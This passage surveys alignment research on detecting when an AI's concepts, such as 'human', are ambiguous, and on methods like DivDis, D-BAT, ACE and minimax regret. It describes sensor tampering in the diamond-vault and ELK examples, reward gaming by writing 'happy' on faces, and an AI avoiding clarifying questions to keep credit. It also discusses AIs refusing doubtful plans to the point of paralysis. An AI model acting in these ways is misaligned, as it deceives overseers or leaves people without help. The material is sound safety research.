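Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, worked on this missing skill under the name *inductive ambiguity identification*. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes it as detecting cases that the training data leave highly underdetermined, and asking a person only about those. The paper illustrates this with a parable about an army network trained to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. In the training data, every Soviet tank stood in sunshine and every American tank under cloud, so the network learned only to measure brightness. A better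 system would have noticed that it had never seen a Soviet tank on a cloudy day, and asked about one. Something similar did happen in the laboratory of machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich. His team prepared microscope slides of different bugs on different days, and a classifier told the bugs apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

Researchers usually define a case as ambiguous if two hypotheses that fit the training data label it differently. For the concept "human", the hypotheses are candidate extensions, and an upload is ambiguous because the body rule and the mind rule label it differently. What counts as ambiguous depends heavily on which hypotheses the system considers. If it considers every possible labelling, every case outside its training examples is ambiguous, and if it considers only one rule, no case is. Taylor and colleagues add that a system could represent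 ambiguity without a list of hypotheses, by assigning probabilities directly to the possible answers. But the two methods with the strictest guarantees both check for differences between hypotheses.

### Answering only when every hypothesis agrees

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, describe learning as a game:

1. The learner gets a list of hypotheses, one of which is true.
2. An opponent secretly picks the true one, then presents cases in any order it likes.
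3. For each case, the learner either answers or says "I don't know".
4. One wrong answer loses the game. After each "I don't know", the learner sees the correct label.

There is also a limit, fixed in advance, on how often the learner can output "I don't know." The rules don't require future cases to resemble past ones, so they suit an AI whose actions could bring uploads into existence.

If the list is finite and the labels contain no errors, a simple strategy works. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels so far and answers only when they all agree. Otherwise it outputs "I don't know", receives the label and drops the hypotheses that predicted a different one. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N hypotheses gives that output at most N − 1 times.

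Li and colleagues describe a bar where one customer starts a fight whenever he is present, unless a particular peacemaker is there too. Ten regulars can form 1,024 groups, but there are only 10 × 9 = 90 ways to assign the two roles, so the owner needs to say "I don't know" at most 89 times.

The same strategy works on the twelve simple rules for "human" that fitted the examples of adults, chairs and infants. Six of them count an upload as human and six don't, so the learner outputs "I don't know". If its overseer labels the upload "not human", the six remaining rules all exclude a simulated person who has a human-like mind and none of the other features, so the learner can classify that case without another label. If the overseer labels the upload "human", four of the remaining rules include the simulated person and two don't, so the learner needs a label for that case too.

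With more complicated concepts, a learner that avoids mistakes by saying "I don't know" can need to say it impractically often. Suppose that being human means having every feature on an unknown checklist drawn from n features. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "not human" when unsure. It will be wrong at most n + 1 times, and each wrong guess is a failure to recognise a human. A learner that may never be wrong might have to say "I don't know" a number of times that grows like 2^(n/2). For 100 features, the first learner makes at most 101 mistakes, while the second might say "I don't know" roughly a million billion times.

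The learner needs more answers when labellers disagree, because it has to estimate what share of people would call an upload human, as one estimates the bias of a coin. Under the formula in *Knows What It Knows*, it needs 738 answers about that one kind of case to be 95 per cent confident that its estimate is within five percentage points of the true share.

Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, apply the same principle to a fixed set of training examples, so their system cannot request more labels. Given a family of possible models, the system returns an output for a new case only if every model that fits the examples gives that output. Otherwise it returns "don't know". The family can be infinite, but Khani and colleagues prove that comparing two suitably random members is enough to check whether they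 all agree.

Their system translates questions about American geography into a formal language that a computer can answer. From "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", it can work out how to translate "area of Ohio" by subtracting the first phrase from the second and adding the third. After training on 600 questions, it fully translated 59 per cent of 280 new ones and made no mistakes. The best earlier system got about 91 per cent right, but with no guarantee that any individual answer was correct.

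In the four-feature example, an adult is (1, 1, 1, 1), an infant is (1, 1, 1, 0), a chair is (0, 0, 0, 0) and an upload is (0, 0, 1, 1). If each feature contributes a fixed amount to being human, this method correctly returns "don't know" for the upload, because adding, subtracting and scaling the other three examples can't produce it. Body, parents and mind have the same value in each of those examples, but an upload has a mind without a body or parents.

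Both guarantees require the true hypothesis to be among those the system considers. Suppose people label an upload "human" because they believe it is conscious, but none of the system's rules includes consciousness. Every remaining rule will then count any software with the same four features as human, including an emulation that feels nothing. Because the rules agree, the system will give this wrong answer without checking with a person. The geography test had a milder version of this problem because real English violates some of the method's assumptions, so the perfect score was better than the theory guaranteed.

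MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk by Jessica Taylor, acknowledges that the real world won't be among a system's hypotheses, because those hypotheses have to fit inside the system. Taylor has explored a weaker condition: the system's prior may be wrong, but it must give each possibility at least 1/k of the probability that a correct prior would. Early results were promising for some simple kinds of learning. Efficient methods that never guess wrongly exist only for small or simple families of hypotheses, not for neural networks. All of this assumes that a correct label exists for the overseer to reveal, which is doubtful for uploads.

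### Looking for novelty and disagreement

Nobody can check every hypothesis that a large neural network might have learned, so engineers use signals that are easier to compute. An out-of-distribution detector, for example, measures how much a new input differs from the training inputs. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) points out that such a detector typically needs no labels, whereas recognising an ambiguous case requires them. Without labels, a detector may register that an upload is new, but it can't determine whether the new features matter to whether the upload is human.

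Even the measure of novelty can be wrong. One method trains a model on typical inputs and flags any new input to which the model assigns a low probability. With photographs, most of the loss in probability comes from random noise in the image, so a model trained on faces can assign a higher probability to a smooth picture of something else than to a real face.

Some research on ambiguity addresses a different problem, that of unclear inputs. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) calls an input truly ambiguous if more than one label has some probability of being correct. Walking closer would settle whether a figure in thick fog is a person or a shop dummy, but looking more closely at an upload doesn't settle whether it is human.

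An ensemble comes closer to measuring ambiguity as defined by rival hypotheses. Engineers train several copies of a model on the same data, test them on the new case, and treat disagreement, like that among D'Amour's networks, as a warning. But the copies learn only the rules that the training method tends to produce, which may be far fewer than the rules that fit the examples. Suppose each of ten copies independently has a 60 per cent chance of learning a rule that includes uploads. They will all agree less than 1 per cent of the time, so the ensemble almost always detects the ambiguity. If the training method favours one rule so strongly that each copy has a 99 per cent chance of learning it, all ten will agree about 90 per cent of the time, even though the examples leave the case just as ambiguous. One possible remedy is to train the copies to disagree.

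Conformal prediction, another statistical method, returns a set of labels that contains the correct one in, say, 95 per cent of cases. An ambiguous case should usually get more than one label. However, the guarantee depends on new cases coming from much the same source as old ones. Even when it holds, Taylor and colleagues think 95 per cent is not enough where a single error could be disastrous.

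### Harmless novelty and dangerous familiarity

Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault and has to judge whether the diamond is still there. The diamond lay in many positions during training, so the AI shouldn't treat a new position as suspicious. Now suppose someone turns the diamond into its mirror image. Nothing like this happened in training, but the owner still has her diamond and has no reason to mind.

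A surgical AI that judges whether a patient is healthy should ignore small changes of position. But a patient whose whole body became its mirror image would starve, because she couldn't live on any food on Earth. The same transformation can make no difference in another case that is equally far from the training data, so a detector that measures only novelty can't tell the two cases apart. Designers want a warning about cases that are new in a way people care about.

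Programmers could ask the AI to flag every new case, since a pointless question does little harm. But nearly everything is new in some respect. With 100 yes/no features there are about 10³⁰ combinations, so almost every person the AI meets will have a combination it has never seen. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares imagines a system that spends a week asking its programmers about differences in elevation, and asks whether people need brains only long after the programmers have lost interest. Humans find it obvious that brains matter more than whether someone is standing on a mountain, but the system may not.

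This is only partly circular. The system does need some understanding of human values to notice where that understanding runs out, but to raise the question of brains, it needs to know only that people *might* care about them, which is much easier than knowing what they would conclude. A system that has read a lot of human argument should have plenty of evidence about what people tend to care about. It would have less evidence about a feature that nobody has thought to argue about, as was the case with mirror-image patients until recently.

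The opposite failure occurs when an ambiguous case looks ordinary. A simulated person on a video call may have a familiar face, a plausible childhood and a sense of humour. If the system's inputs are pictures and words, every feature it can measure matches the training examples, so a novelty detector won't flag the case, and neither will an ensemble whose members all rely on those features. Taylor and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an AI that should provide lunch produces an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from the camera's angle. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes plans that tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is really happening.

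Preferences shaped by an AI are also hard to notice. A request for dessert looks ordinary whether or not an assistant has shaped it, so a system would have to examine how the person came to want dessert to find anything unusual.

An AI that searches for high-scoring plans makes such cases more likely. Suppose a detector catches 999 of every 1,000 misleading plans. If the AI considers a million misleading plans, 1,000 will pass, and it will pick whichever scores highest. A detector's error rate on cases that arise by chance is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on cases that an AI has selected.

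### Watching for signs of confusion

Byrnes suggests monitoring the AI's thoughts as well as its inputs. He is cautiously optimistic that a simple program could recognise when an AI's learned concepts and preferences are breaking down, without understanding what the AI was thinking about. In the brain-like systems he has in mind, the program could look for a plan whose scores are unusually uncertain, classifiers that normally agree but suddenly give opposite results, or a reaction that swings between approval and disapproval as the system considers different aspects of the same plan.

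This has an advantage over examining inputs, because an AI may have information that no camera shows. If an AI plans to replace a woman with a convincing simulation, the video will look ordinary but the plan will involve software. Byrnes has separately proposed training 30,000 classifiers, one for each word in the dictionary, to show programmers roughly what an AI is thinking. A plan to replace someone with a simulation might strongly activate the "person" and "software" classifiers together, in a way that no video of ordinary life ever did. A monitor could flag that combination without a theory of what makes someone human.

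Byrnes calls detection the easier half of concept extrapolation because the detector only has to raise an alarm. The harder half is deciding what the AI should do next, and there is no obvious fact to check an answer against. He asks, for instance, what "human flourishing" would mean in a future of people merged with computers and superintelligent octopuses. Still, he admits that he doesn't quite know how to build the detector and has no airtight argument that it would be enough.

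The signs could also be missing when they are most needed, because they appear only when the AI is uncertain. If it has learned to recognise humans by their bodies, it may classify an upload as non-human with high confidence, and its classifiers will agree. Edwin likewise called the first aeroplane an "ave" without hesitation.

### Ambiguous questions put to language models

Most recent experiments on ambiguity detection use language models, whose users constantly ask vague questions. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers vary isn't a good enough test. "What is the capital of Georgia?" may get the answers Tbilisi and Atlanta, and "Where is the Colosseum?" may get Rome, Italy and Europe, but only the answers about Georgia conflict. Lee and colleagues therefore call a question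 ambiguous if it has valid answers that can't all be true under one interpretation.

Their detector first uses a small classifier to pick out garbled or incomplete questions. For the rest, a language model generates up to ten different answers, and a second model checks whether each pair is contradictory. On a new collection of 4,703 questions, the detector scored up to 10.4 per cent higher than nine other methods for ambiguous questions and up to 21.6 per cent higher for unambiguous ones, on a standard accuracy measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. They also found 206 questions that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous although the answers were compatible. However, the ambiguity was often easy to see, since about two thirds of the ambiguous questions in the collection were garbled or incomplete.

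A model may also be uncertain for reasons that have nothing to do with ambiguity. Suppose it gives each of two answers a 50 per cent chance, which is one bit of uncertainty. This could happen in three ways:

- Someone asks "Who won the race?", and the model knows the winners of two races but not which race the person means. Asking removes the whole bit.
- Someone asks how a fair coin will land. The question is clear, and no clarification or better model would help.
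- Someone asks a clear question about an obscure race, and two versions of the model confidently name different winners. More knowledge would help, but a clarifying question would not.

In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) call these specification, residual and epistemic uncertainty. They define specification uncertainty as how much learning the person's intention is expected to reduce the error of the best possible prediction. They tested which kind best identifies questions that need clarifying. Each score below is the chance that an underspecified question gets a higher uncertainty value than a clear one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

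| Measure | Deliberately damaged questions | Ambiguous factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Specification uncertainty | 0.77–0.79 | 0.60–0.67 |
| Residual uncertainty | 0.54–0.58 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.52–0.53 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Total uncertainty, without considering clarifications | 0.73–0.78 | 0.49–0.50 |

For damaged questions, total uncertainty did nearly as well as the new measure, specification uncertainty. For the others, total uncertainty was useless. Specification uncertainty did clearly better on those, but still ranked the wrong question first at least a third of the time.

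A model can also learn to state the ambiguity. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model to list the possible interpretations of a request and answer each one. In a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", for example, the budget may or may not apply to the horror films. The training rewarded the model for covering all the valid answers to an ambiguous request and for not inventing extra readings of a clear one. The model covered more valid answers than the comparison methods. But the training data had to include several correct answers to each ambiguous request, so somebody had already noticed the ambiguity. Data for teaching a system to distinguish types of ambiguity are even scarcer. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a position paper on judging whether one sentence follows from another, points out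 that no gold-standard labels exist for these types.

These methods could help with a goal such as "protect humans" when people have already discussed the difficulty. Suppose a building contains 40 living people and a computer that runs 1,000 uploads, and someone asks a language model how many humans are inside. A test for contradictions will detect the ambiguity if the model generates both 40 and 1,040 as answers, but not if it generates only 40, because the test then has no second answer to compare.

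The experiments also assume that the user has a particular meaning in mind and can supply it. Someone who asks who won the race knows which race they mean, but a designer who wrote "protect humans" may never have formed a view about uploads. In that case the concept itself is incomplete, not just the wording of the request. Uncertainty about which of several learned rules is right is closer to epistemic uncertainty, and the measure of that did little better than chance in the table. The questions tested for unclear wording, so those scores don't show that the measure would fail on uploads, but they give no reason to expect it to succeed either.

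A model that answers questions also loses little by asking for clarification, but an AI with a goal may lose a great deal. If counting the uploads would give it credit for 1,000 extra humans, it risks losing that credit by asking whether they count.

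## Can a system work out the rival ways to extend a concept?

An ensemble can miss an ambiguity when all its members learn the same rule for "human", even though several rules fit the examples. Some researchers therefore train predictors to find the rival rules. Each predictor must classify the labelled examples correctly, but the training also pushes them to give different answers on new, unlabelled cases. If this works, one predictor might recognise humans by their bodies and another by their minds, and people can then decide which rule they meant.

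*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) gives a medical example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs also show a drain. A classifier trained on these X-rays can learn to detect drains instead, and then do badly on untreated patients. A better system would learn both a collapsed-lung detector and a drain detector, and let doctors choose between them.

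### Three ways to make predictors disagree

DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, uses one neural network with several "heads". The heads share most of the network, but each makes its own prediction. Training minimises

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ)

where fᵢ is head number i, and λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the last two terms count.

- *L_xent* is the usual penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions on the labelled examples. It keeps every head consistent with them.
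- *L_MI* is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled cases, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. It is zero if the answers are statistically independent.
- *L_reg* compares how often a head gives each answer on the unlabelled cases with how often the designers expect that answer.

Suppose the labelled examples are ordinary adults and chairs. The unlabelled pool has equal numbers of adults, chairs, uploads and brain-dead patients on ventilators, who have a living body but no working mind. A head that classifies by body labels the adults and the patients as human, while a head that classifies by mind labels the adults and the uploads as human. Knowing one head's answer gives no information about the other's, so L_MI is zero. If both heads classify by body, their answers share one bit of information, the maximum for yes/no answers.

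If the penalty were on agreement, a head could satisfy it by reversing whatever the body head predicts on the pool, which still relies on bodies. A mutual information penalty also penalises this reversal, because a head that always gives the opposite answer shares one bit with the body head, just as a head that always agrees does.

L_reg also rules out a head that labels the training examples correctly but calls everything in the pool human. Such a head would be independent of every other head, but it would not be a useful rival. To use this term, the designers have to guess what share of the new cases are human. Lee and colleagues found that their results were not very sensitive to the guess. But if the pool were mostly uploads, guessing the share would come close to guessing whether uploads are human.

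Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It does penalise agreement. The designers train one model in the ordinary way, then train another to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the finished model on the unlabelled cases. For each of these cases, the new model receives the penalty

−log[p₁(human) × p₂(not human) + p₁(not human) × p₂(human)]

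where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the models disagree if each picks its answer at random with those probabilities. If both give an upload a 90 per cent chance of being human, they disagree with probability 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If one gives 90 per cent and the other 10, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20. Pagliardini and colleagues train the models one after the other because training them together was unstable.

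Both methods implicitly assume how often the rivals should disagree. Suppose the pool is more realistic, with 450 adults, 450 chairs, 50 uploads and 50 brain-dead patients. The body rule and the mind rule disagree about only 100 of these 1,000 cases. D-BAT still pushes its models to disagree about all 1,000, including the adults. DivDis pushes its heads towards independence, and heads that each classify half the pool as human are independent only if they disagree about 500 cases. At least 400 of those must be adults or chairs.

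*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) defines the *mix rate* as the share of unlabelled cases on which the rival extensions disagree. Designers using its method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), need to supply only a lower limit on this rate. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong and Gorman work, partly funded the research.

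With two predictors and a lower limit of 10 per cent, ACE searches the pool of 1,000 for the 50 cases that the predictors are most likely to label (human, not human), and the 50 that they are most likely to label (not human, human). It then treats these tentative labels as if they were correct and trains both predictors to be more confident in them:

L = (1/50) Σ [ℓ(human | x, θ₁) + ℓ(not human | x, θ₂)] + (1/50) Σ [ℓ(not human | x, θ₁) + ℓ(human | x, θ₂)]

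The sums run over only the two groups of 50, so the other 900 cases don't affect this part of the loss. Here ℓ is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict a label, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the two predictors. ACE repeats the selection throughout training, so small accidental differences between the predictors can grow into distinct rules.

Daniels and colleagues prove when the correct pair of rules gets the lowest possible loss. D-BAT requires a mix rate of 100 per cent. DivDis requires one particular rate, which is 50 per cent if each rule calls half the cases human. ACE requires only that each kind of disagreement be at least as common as its lower limit. This is an advantage, but it doesn't guarantee that ACE finds the correct pair, because other pairs may score equally well. Ordinary training, with no pressure to disagree, also gives the correct pair the lowest possible loss.

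### Which features come apart

The unlabelled cases do more than set the mix rate. On AXRP, Armstrong explained this with pictures of two handwritten digits, one above the other. In the labelled pictures, a 0 above a 0 has the label "zero" and a 1 above a 1 has the label "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the upper left curve of the top zero predicts the label just as well, as do hundreds of other pieces of the digits.

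If the unlabelled pictures include many with a whole 0 above a whole 1, or the reverse, the useful rivals are "go by the top digit" and "go by the bottom digit". If the unlabelled pictures instead combine the left half of one digit with the right half of another, the useful rivals are different, even though the labelled pictures are the same. Armstrong concluded that the unlabelled data, or an AI's model of the world, determine which extrapolations are possible. He also said that counting exactly two features is a human judgment about what matters.

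A theorem about D-BAT has the same requirement. Suppose colour and shape predict the label equally well in training, and the first model uses only colour. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that the next model will use only shape, provided that the unlabelled cases include the combinations of colour and shape missing from training. With two colours, two shapes and two labels, colour and shape predict different labels in those combinations, so the next model can disagree with the first only by giving the label that shape predicts. Without such cases, training would not favour shape.

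### Tests on pictures and text

Aligned AI built an early benchmark, HappyFaces, around a similar conflict. As Armstrong described it on AXRP, the training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The system is then given images in which the expression and the word conflict, and it has to produce both possible interpretations of the labels, one based on the expression and the other on the word. Armstrong also used this set-up as a toy model of an AI that games its reward, since an AI that can change the text can write "happy" over a miserable face.

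The basic idea worked in experiments from 2022. Lee and colleagues used photographs of land birds and waterbirds, arranged so that every waterbird in the training set was on water and every land bird on land. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, two ordinary networks had an accuracy of 35 per cent and DivDis had 82 per cent. To choose between the heads, DivDis used labels for the pictures on which they disagreed most, and it did better with 4 such labels than two other methods did with 128.

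Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on images in which each digit had its own colour, so every 1 was pink and every 5 was orange. When tested on randomly coloured digits, an ordinary model recognised 12 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The better of the two models trained with their method, D-BAT, recognised 90 per cent.

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE in 2025 on six tasks in which two features matched perfectly in training. The tasks included the birds, celebrity photographs in which hair colour matched gender, and sentence pairs in which contradictions always came with a negation word. The researchers varied the mix rate from 10 to 100 per cent. With a lower limit of 10 per cent, ACE beat the other methods when the true mix rate was 10 per cent. With a lower limit of 50 per cent, it beat them at rates of 50 per cent and above but did poorly below that.

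They also used the original version of the bird task, in which a few training pictures show a bird against the "wrong" background. The methods had only the bird labels for training. The table gives the percentage accuracy at recognising the bird and the background, and the last column gives bird accuracy on the worst combination of the two.

| Method | Bird | Background | Bird, worst combination |
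|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, limit 10% | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| ACE, limit 50% | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |

The background column matters most because it shows whether a method found the rival that nobody had labelled. ACE with the higher limit found it far more reliably than the others. The comparison with D-BAT needs some caution, because D-BAT's scores varied greatly between runs and its developers reported 88.7 per cent for birds on the same benchmark.

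The scores also depend on help that designers would not have with uploads. The experimenters gave each method two heads because they knew there were two concepts to find, but nobody knows how many rivals there are for "human". The experimenters also used the correct test labels to decide which head counted as the bird detector. Designers can raise the lower limit step by step until the loss gets clearly worse, but Daniels and colleagues admit that they chose their cut-off for "clearly worse" somewhat arbitrarily, with knowledge of the right answers.

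One of their experiments is closer to a safety problem. A model predicts whether an AI's actions will produce good readings on a set of sensors, such as readings showing that a diamond is still in its vault. The readings are always accurate in the trusted training cases, but in the other cases the AI sometimes tampers with the sensors. "The diamond is in the vault" and "the sensors show that it is" are therefore rival concepts that match perfectly in the trusted cases.

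The experimenters knew that the AI never tampers when the diamond is safe, so they set ACE to look for disagreement in one direction only. ACE came within one percentage point of the best available method on the diamond task. On a second task, which used generated stories, it clearly beat the simple comparison methods but not the best method. The best method learns from failed tampering, in which some sensors contradict others. ACE doesn't need these contradictions, so it might still work against an AI whose tampering never produces any. The models tested had 350 million and one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

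### When diversification fails

These methods can also produce predictors that all get the training labels right but disagree because of a feature irrelevant to the intended concept. Daniels and colleagues list this as one of ACE's two fundamental limitations, along with its sensitivity to the lower limit.

A 2024 paper, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD stands for out-of-distribution), examined how much the results depend on the designers' other choices. Using the second-best learning algorithm instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on the bird photographs and on pictures of household and office objects. The best choice of algorithm and the best choice of unlabelled data also depended on each other. Training more predictors didn't solve these problems in practice.

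The last result suggests that using a hundred heads instead of two may still not cover every candidate extension of "human", and all hundred may miss the rule that people would endorse. A designer also couldn't pick the best algorithm by its test scores, because uploads have no agreed labels.

### Reaching the coin

In all these tests the system only sorts pictures or texts, but rival goals are also a problem for agents that act. The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" explain the reward equally well. When researchers move the coin, trained agents tend to run past it to the end of the level, which is a case of goal misgeneralisation.

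One remedy is to put the coin elsewhere in some of the training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier team's finding that doing this in 2 per cent of levels was enough to prevent the failure in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study what happens when such levels are rarer.

They define an agent's *regret* in a level as the difference between the best score that any agent could get there and the score this agent gets:

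G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, and V is the expected score under the intended goal. Ordinary training maximises the average score over the training levels. Suppose the highest possible score is 1, and an agent that always runs to the right scores 1 in 99 per cent of levels and 0 in the rest. It loses 0.01 on average, so if training stops once an agent is within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop with this agent.

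Minimax regret training adds an adversary, a program that picks the levels on which the agent has the highest regret. It would pick the levels with the coin elsewhere, where this agent's regret is 1, so the agent would have to learn to go to the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent comes within ε of the best result in this contest, it also scores within ε of the best possible under any mixture of the available levels.

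They tested the idea in three mazes with a simulated mouse. In one, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" competes with "go to the cheese". Ordinary training produced mice that went to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training levels. All the regret-based methods produced mice that went to the cheese when it was elsewhere in only 1 per cent. The most advanced adversary succeeded in all three mazes even when one training level in 100,000 distinguished the rival goals. But it used a program that calculated the best possible score exactly, which is feasible for a small maze but for few other tasks. When the same adversary had to estimate the best score, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze, where the mouse collected keys to open chests.

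Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that developers can train the agent in situations that distinguish the goals, and that they have a reliable reward for the intended goal in those situations. For an AI that protects humans, developers could perhaps meet the first assumption by building a simulated world with uploads in it. The reward in that world would still have to specify whether switching off an upload counts as a death. Minimax regret could then help enforce the developers' decision about uploads, but it can't produce a list of options.

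### A pool of cases that do not exist

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can list rival ways to extend "human" without being given the right answer about uploads, which makes them better suited to this concept. But they need unlabelled cases in which the relevant features, which usually occur together, occur apart. Researchers can photograph waterbirds on land, but they can't collect examples of uploads because none exist.

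Real edge cases of other kinds could fill part of the pool. Brain-dead patients, for instance, have a living human body but no working mind. Suppose two predictors have learned to disagree about these patients. The one that classifies them as human may be using the rule "body" or the rule "body or mind", and the other may be using "mind" or "body and mind". Within each pair, the rules give opposite answers about uploads, so the disagreement shows that there is a choice between body and mind but not how either predictor would classify an upload.

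Stand-ins that look less like the missing cases might also help. Pagliardini and colleagues tested this with pictures that join a digit to a photograph of a car or truck. With unlabelled pictures of the same kind, D-BAT reached 73 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. When they replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled pictures with frogs, cats and other things, accuracy fell to 58 per cent. In a similar test with clothes, changing the unlabelled pictures lowered accuracy only from 95 to 89 per cent. These results suggest that stand-ins can work, but we can't predict from them how well brain-dead patients would stand in for uploads.

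The remaining option is to invent the cases, by simulating them or describing them in words. Whoever writes the pool of cases then decides which rivals can appear. The twelve simple rules from the four-feature example all fit ordinary adults, infants and chairs. The table shows how many groups these rules split into as the pool includes more kinds of case.

| Cases in the pool | Groups of rules it can tell apart |
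|---|---|
| Ordinary people and chairs | 1 |
| The same, plus uploads | 2 |
| The same, plus simulated people | 3 |
| The same, plus brain-dead patients | 5 |
| The same, plus people grown from a synthetic genome | 7 |

Until the last row, "has a human body" and "has human parents" are in the same group, because every case has both features or neither. An author who never thinks of synthetic genomes won't see that these are rival rules. Adding more heads won't help either, because the pool contains no case on which the two rules could differ.

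Consciousness is harder still to separate from other features. If every upload in the pool talks warmly about its children, then conversation, memory and feeling always occur together, as they did in ordinary people. The author could add an upload that talks the same way but feels nothing. A system trained on text could use this case, because the text can state that the upload feels nothing. A system that only watches the upload could not, because it would receive the same inputs whether or not the upload had feelings.

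Invented cases can also lead a predictor to disagree with its rival for the wrong reason. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that D-BAT fails to find different features when it is easier for a model to tell the unlabelled data from the training data than to find those features. If the labelled examples are videos of real people and the uploads are computer-generated, a predictor can disagree with its rival by learning to spot computer graphics. Its rule would seem to exclude uploads when it actually excludes animation. Adding labelled examples of ordinary people and chairs in the same invented style would make this harder.

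Nobody appears to have published a test of this approach on uploads. The closest recent work is about simpler shortcuts in text. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes patterns that recur in them but aren't logically necessary for the task. For each pattern, it also writes a small program to check whether a text has it. Another model later writes altered versions of texts. A similar pair of models could propose features that ordinary people share, then describe beings that have some of them and lack others. The models would probably cover bodies and minds well, because people have written a lot about both. However, *UNMASK* looks for surface patterns such as particular words, and features like consciousness would be much harder to check with a program.

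Other methods try to avoid the separate pool. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes a way to train disagreeing models without one. *DIVERSE*, a more recent method, searches for small modifications to a trained network that preserve its accuracy but change its predictions, without retraining it. It found such variants for handwritten digits, chest X-rays and small photographs. Designers could use either method to get several models that agree about ordinary people. They would still need descriptions or simulations of uploads to test whether the models disagree about uploads, and the models might differ only in irrelevant ways, such as how they treat blurry photographs.

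Even a very thorough author would have trouble with enhanced people. ACE works best when a concept's boundary runs through a gap between clusters of cases, and Daniels and colleagues cite the natural abstraction idea as a reason to expect such gaps. Uploads might form their own cluster, but a pool that included every small step in the alteration of Ruth's family would have no such gap.

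## What should a system do while several extensions remain possible?

An AI may have to act before anyone has chosen between the rival rules for "human". For example, if power runs short, an AI that controls the grid must divide the remaining power between a hospital and a computer running uploads. It could refuse any plan that depends on which rule is chosen, ask someone, look for a plan that works tolerably well under every rule, or try to keep such cases from arising.

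### Refuse when in doubt

Byrnes's simplest proposal is to connect his confusion detector to the AI's choices. When the detector fires, the current plan gets a negative score and the AI drops it. For example, the AI wouldn't scan Alice's brain if it couldn't tell whether the scan would save her or kill her.

A system that avoids doubtful plans risks paralysis, because almost every plan is doubtful in some respect. Byrnes doesn't think an AI that sometimes sits idle is dangerous, unless it is handling an emergency such as a burning aeroplane. It could still do valuable work that has no deadline, such as designing a safer successor. An AI that is always paralysed is a bigger problem. Its programmers would probably reduce its caution little by little until it did something useful, and nobody knows whether the remaining caution would be enough.

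The programmers might have to make the detector much less sensitive. Suppose it fires by mistake on 5 per cent of the steps in a plan, independently each time. A 20-step plan then has a 36 per cent chance of avoiding a false alarm, but a 200-step plan has only about a 1 in 28,500 chance. To give the longer plan a 90 per cent chance, the programmers would have to cut false alarms to about 0.05 per cent of steps. Unless they can build a better detector, they can only do this by lowering the sensitivity of the present one, which will then miss more of the real edge cases.

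There is some evidence that an AI can be more cautious without becoming much less helpful. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut at the University of California, Berkeley, describes an experiment with 12 language models and 144 tasks that involved software tools. The researchers told the models that they could quit a task, and another model rated each attempt for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Detailed instructions about when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Only mentioning the option raised safety by 0.17. However, Plaut acknowledges that the models may have become safer because the instructions talked about risk, rather than because they could quit. Quitting is also a much easier choice in a test than on a power grid, where people can be left without electricity if an AI stops work.

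An agent that can't ask anyone may still be able to learn when to hold back. Plaut and a co-author model an agent that can either follow its trained policy or fall back on a safe default, which always scores zero. The trained policy does well in familiar situations but may do extremely badly in unfamiliar ones. Their algorithm lets the agent try the policy only in situations close enough to familiar ones, and stop using it wherever the results are bad. The longer the agent will run, the less familiar the situations it may try. They prove that its average loss, compared with the best possible choices, shrinks towards zero.

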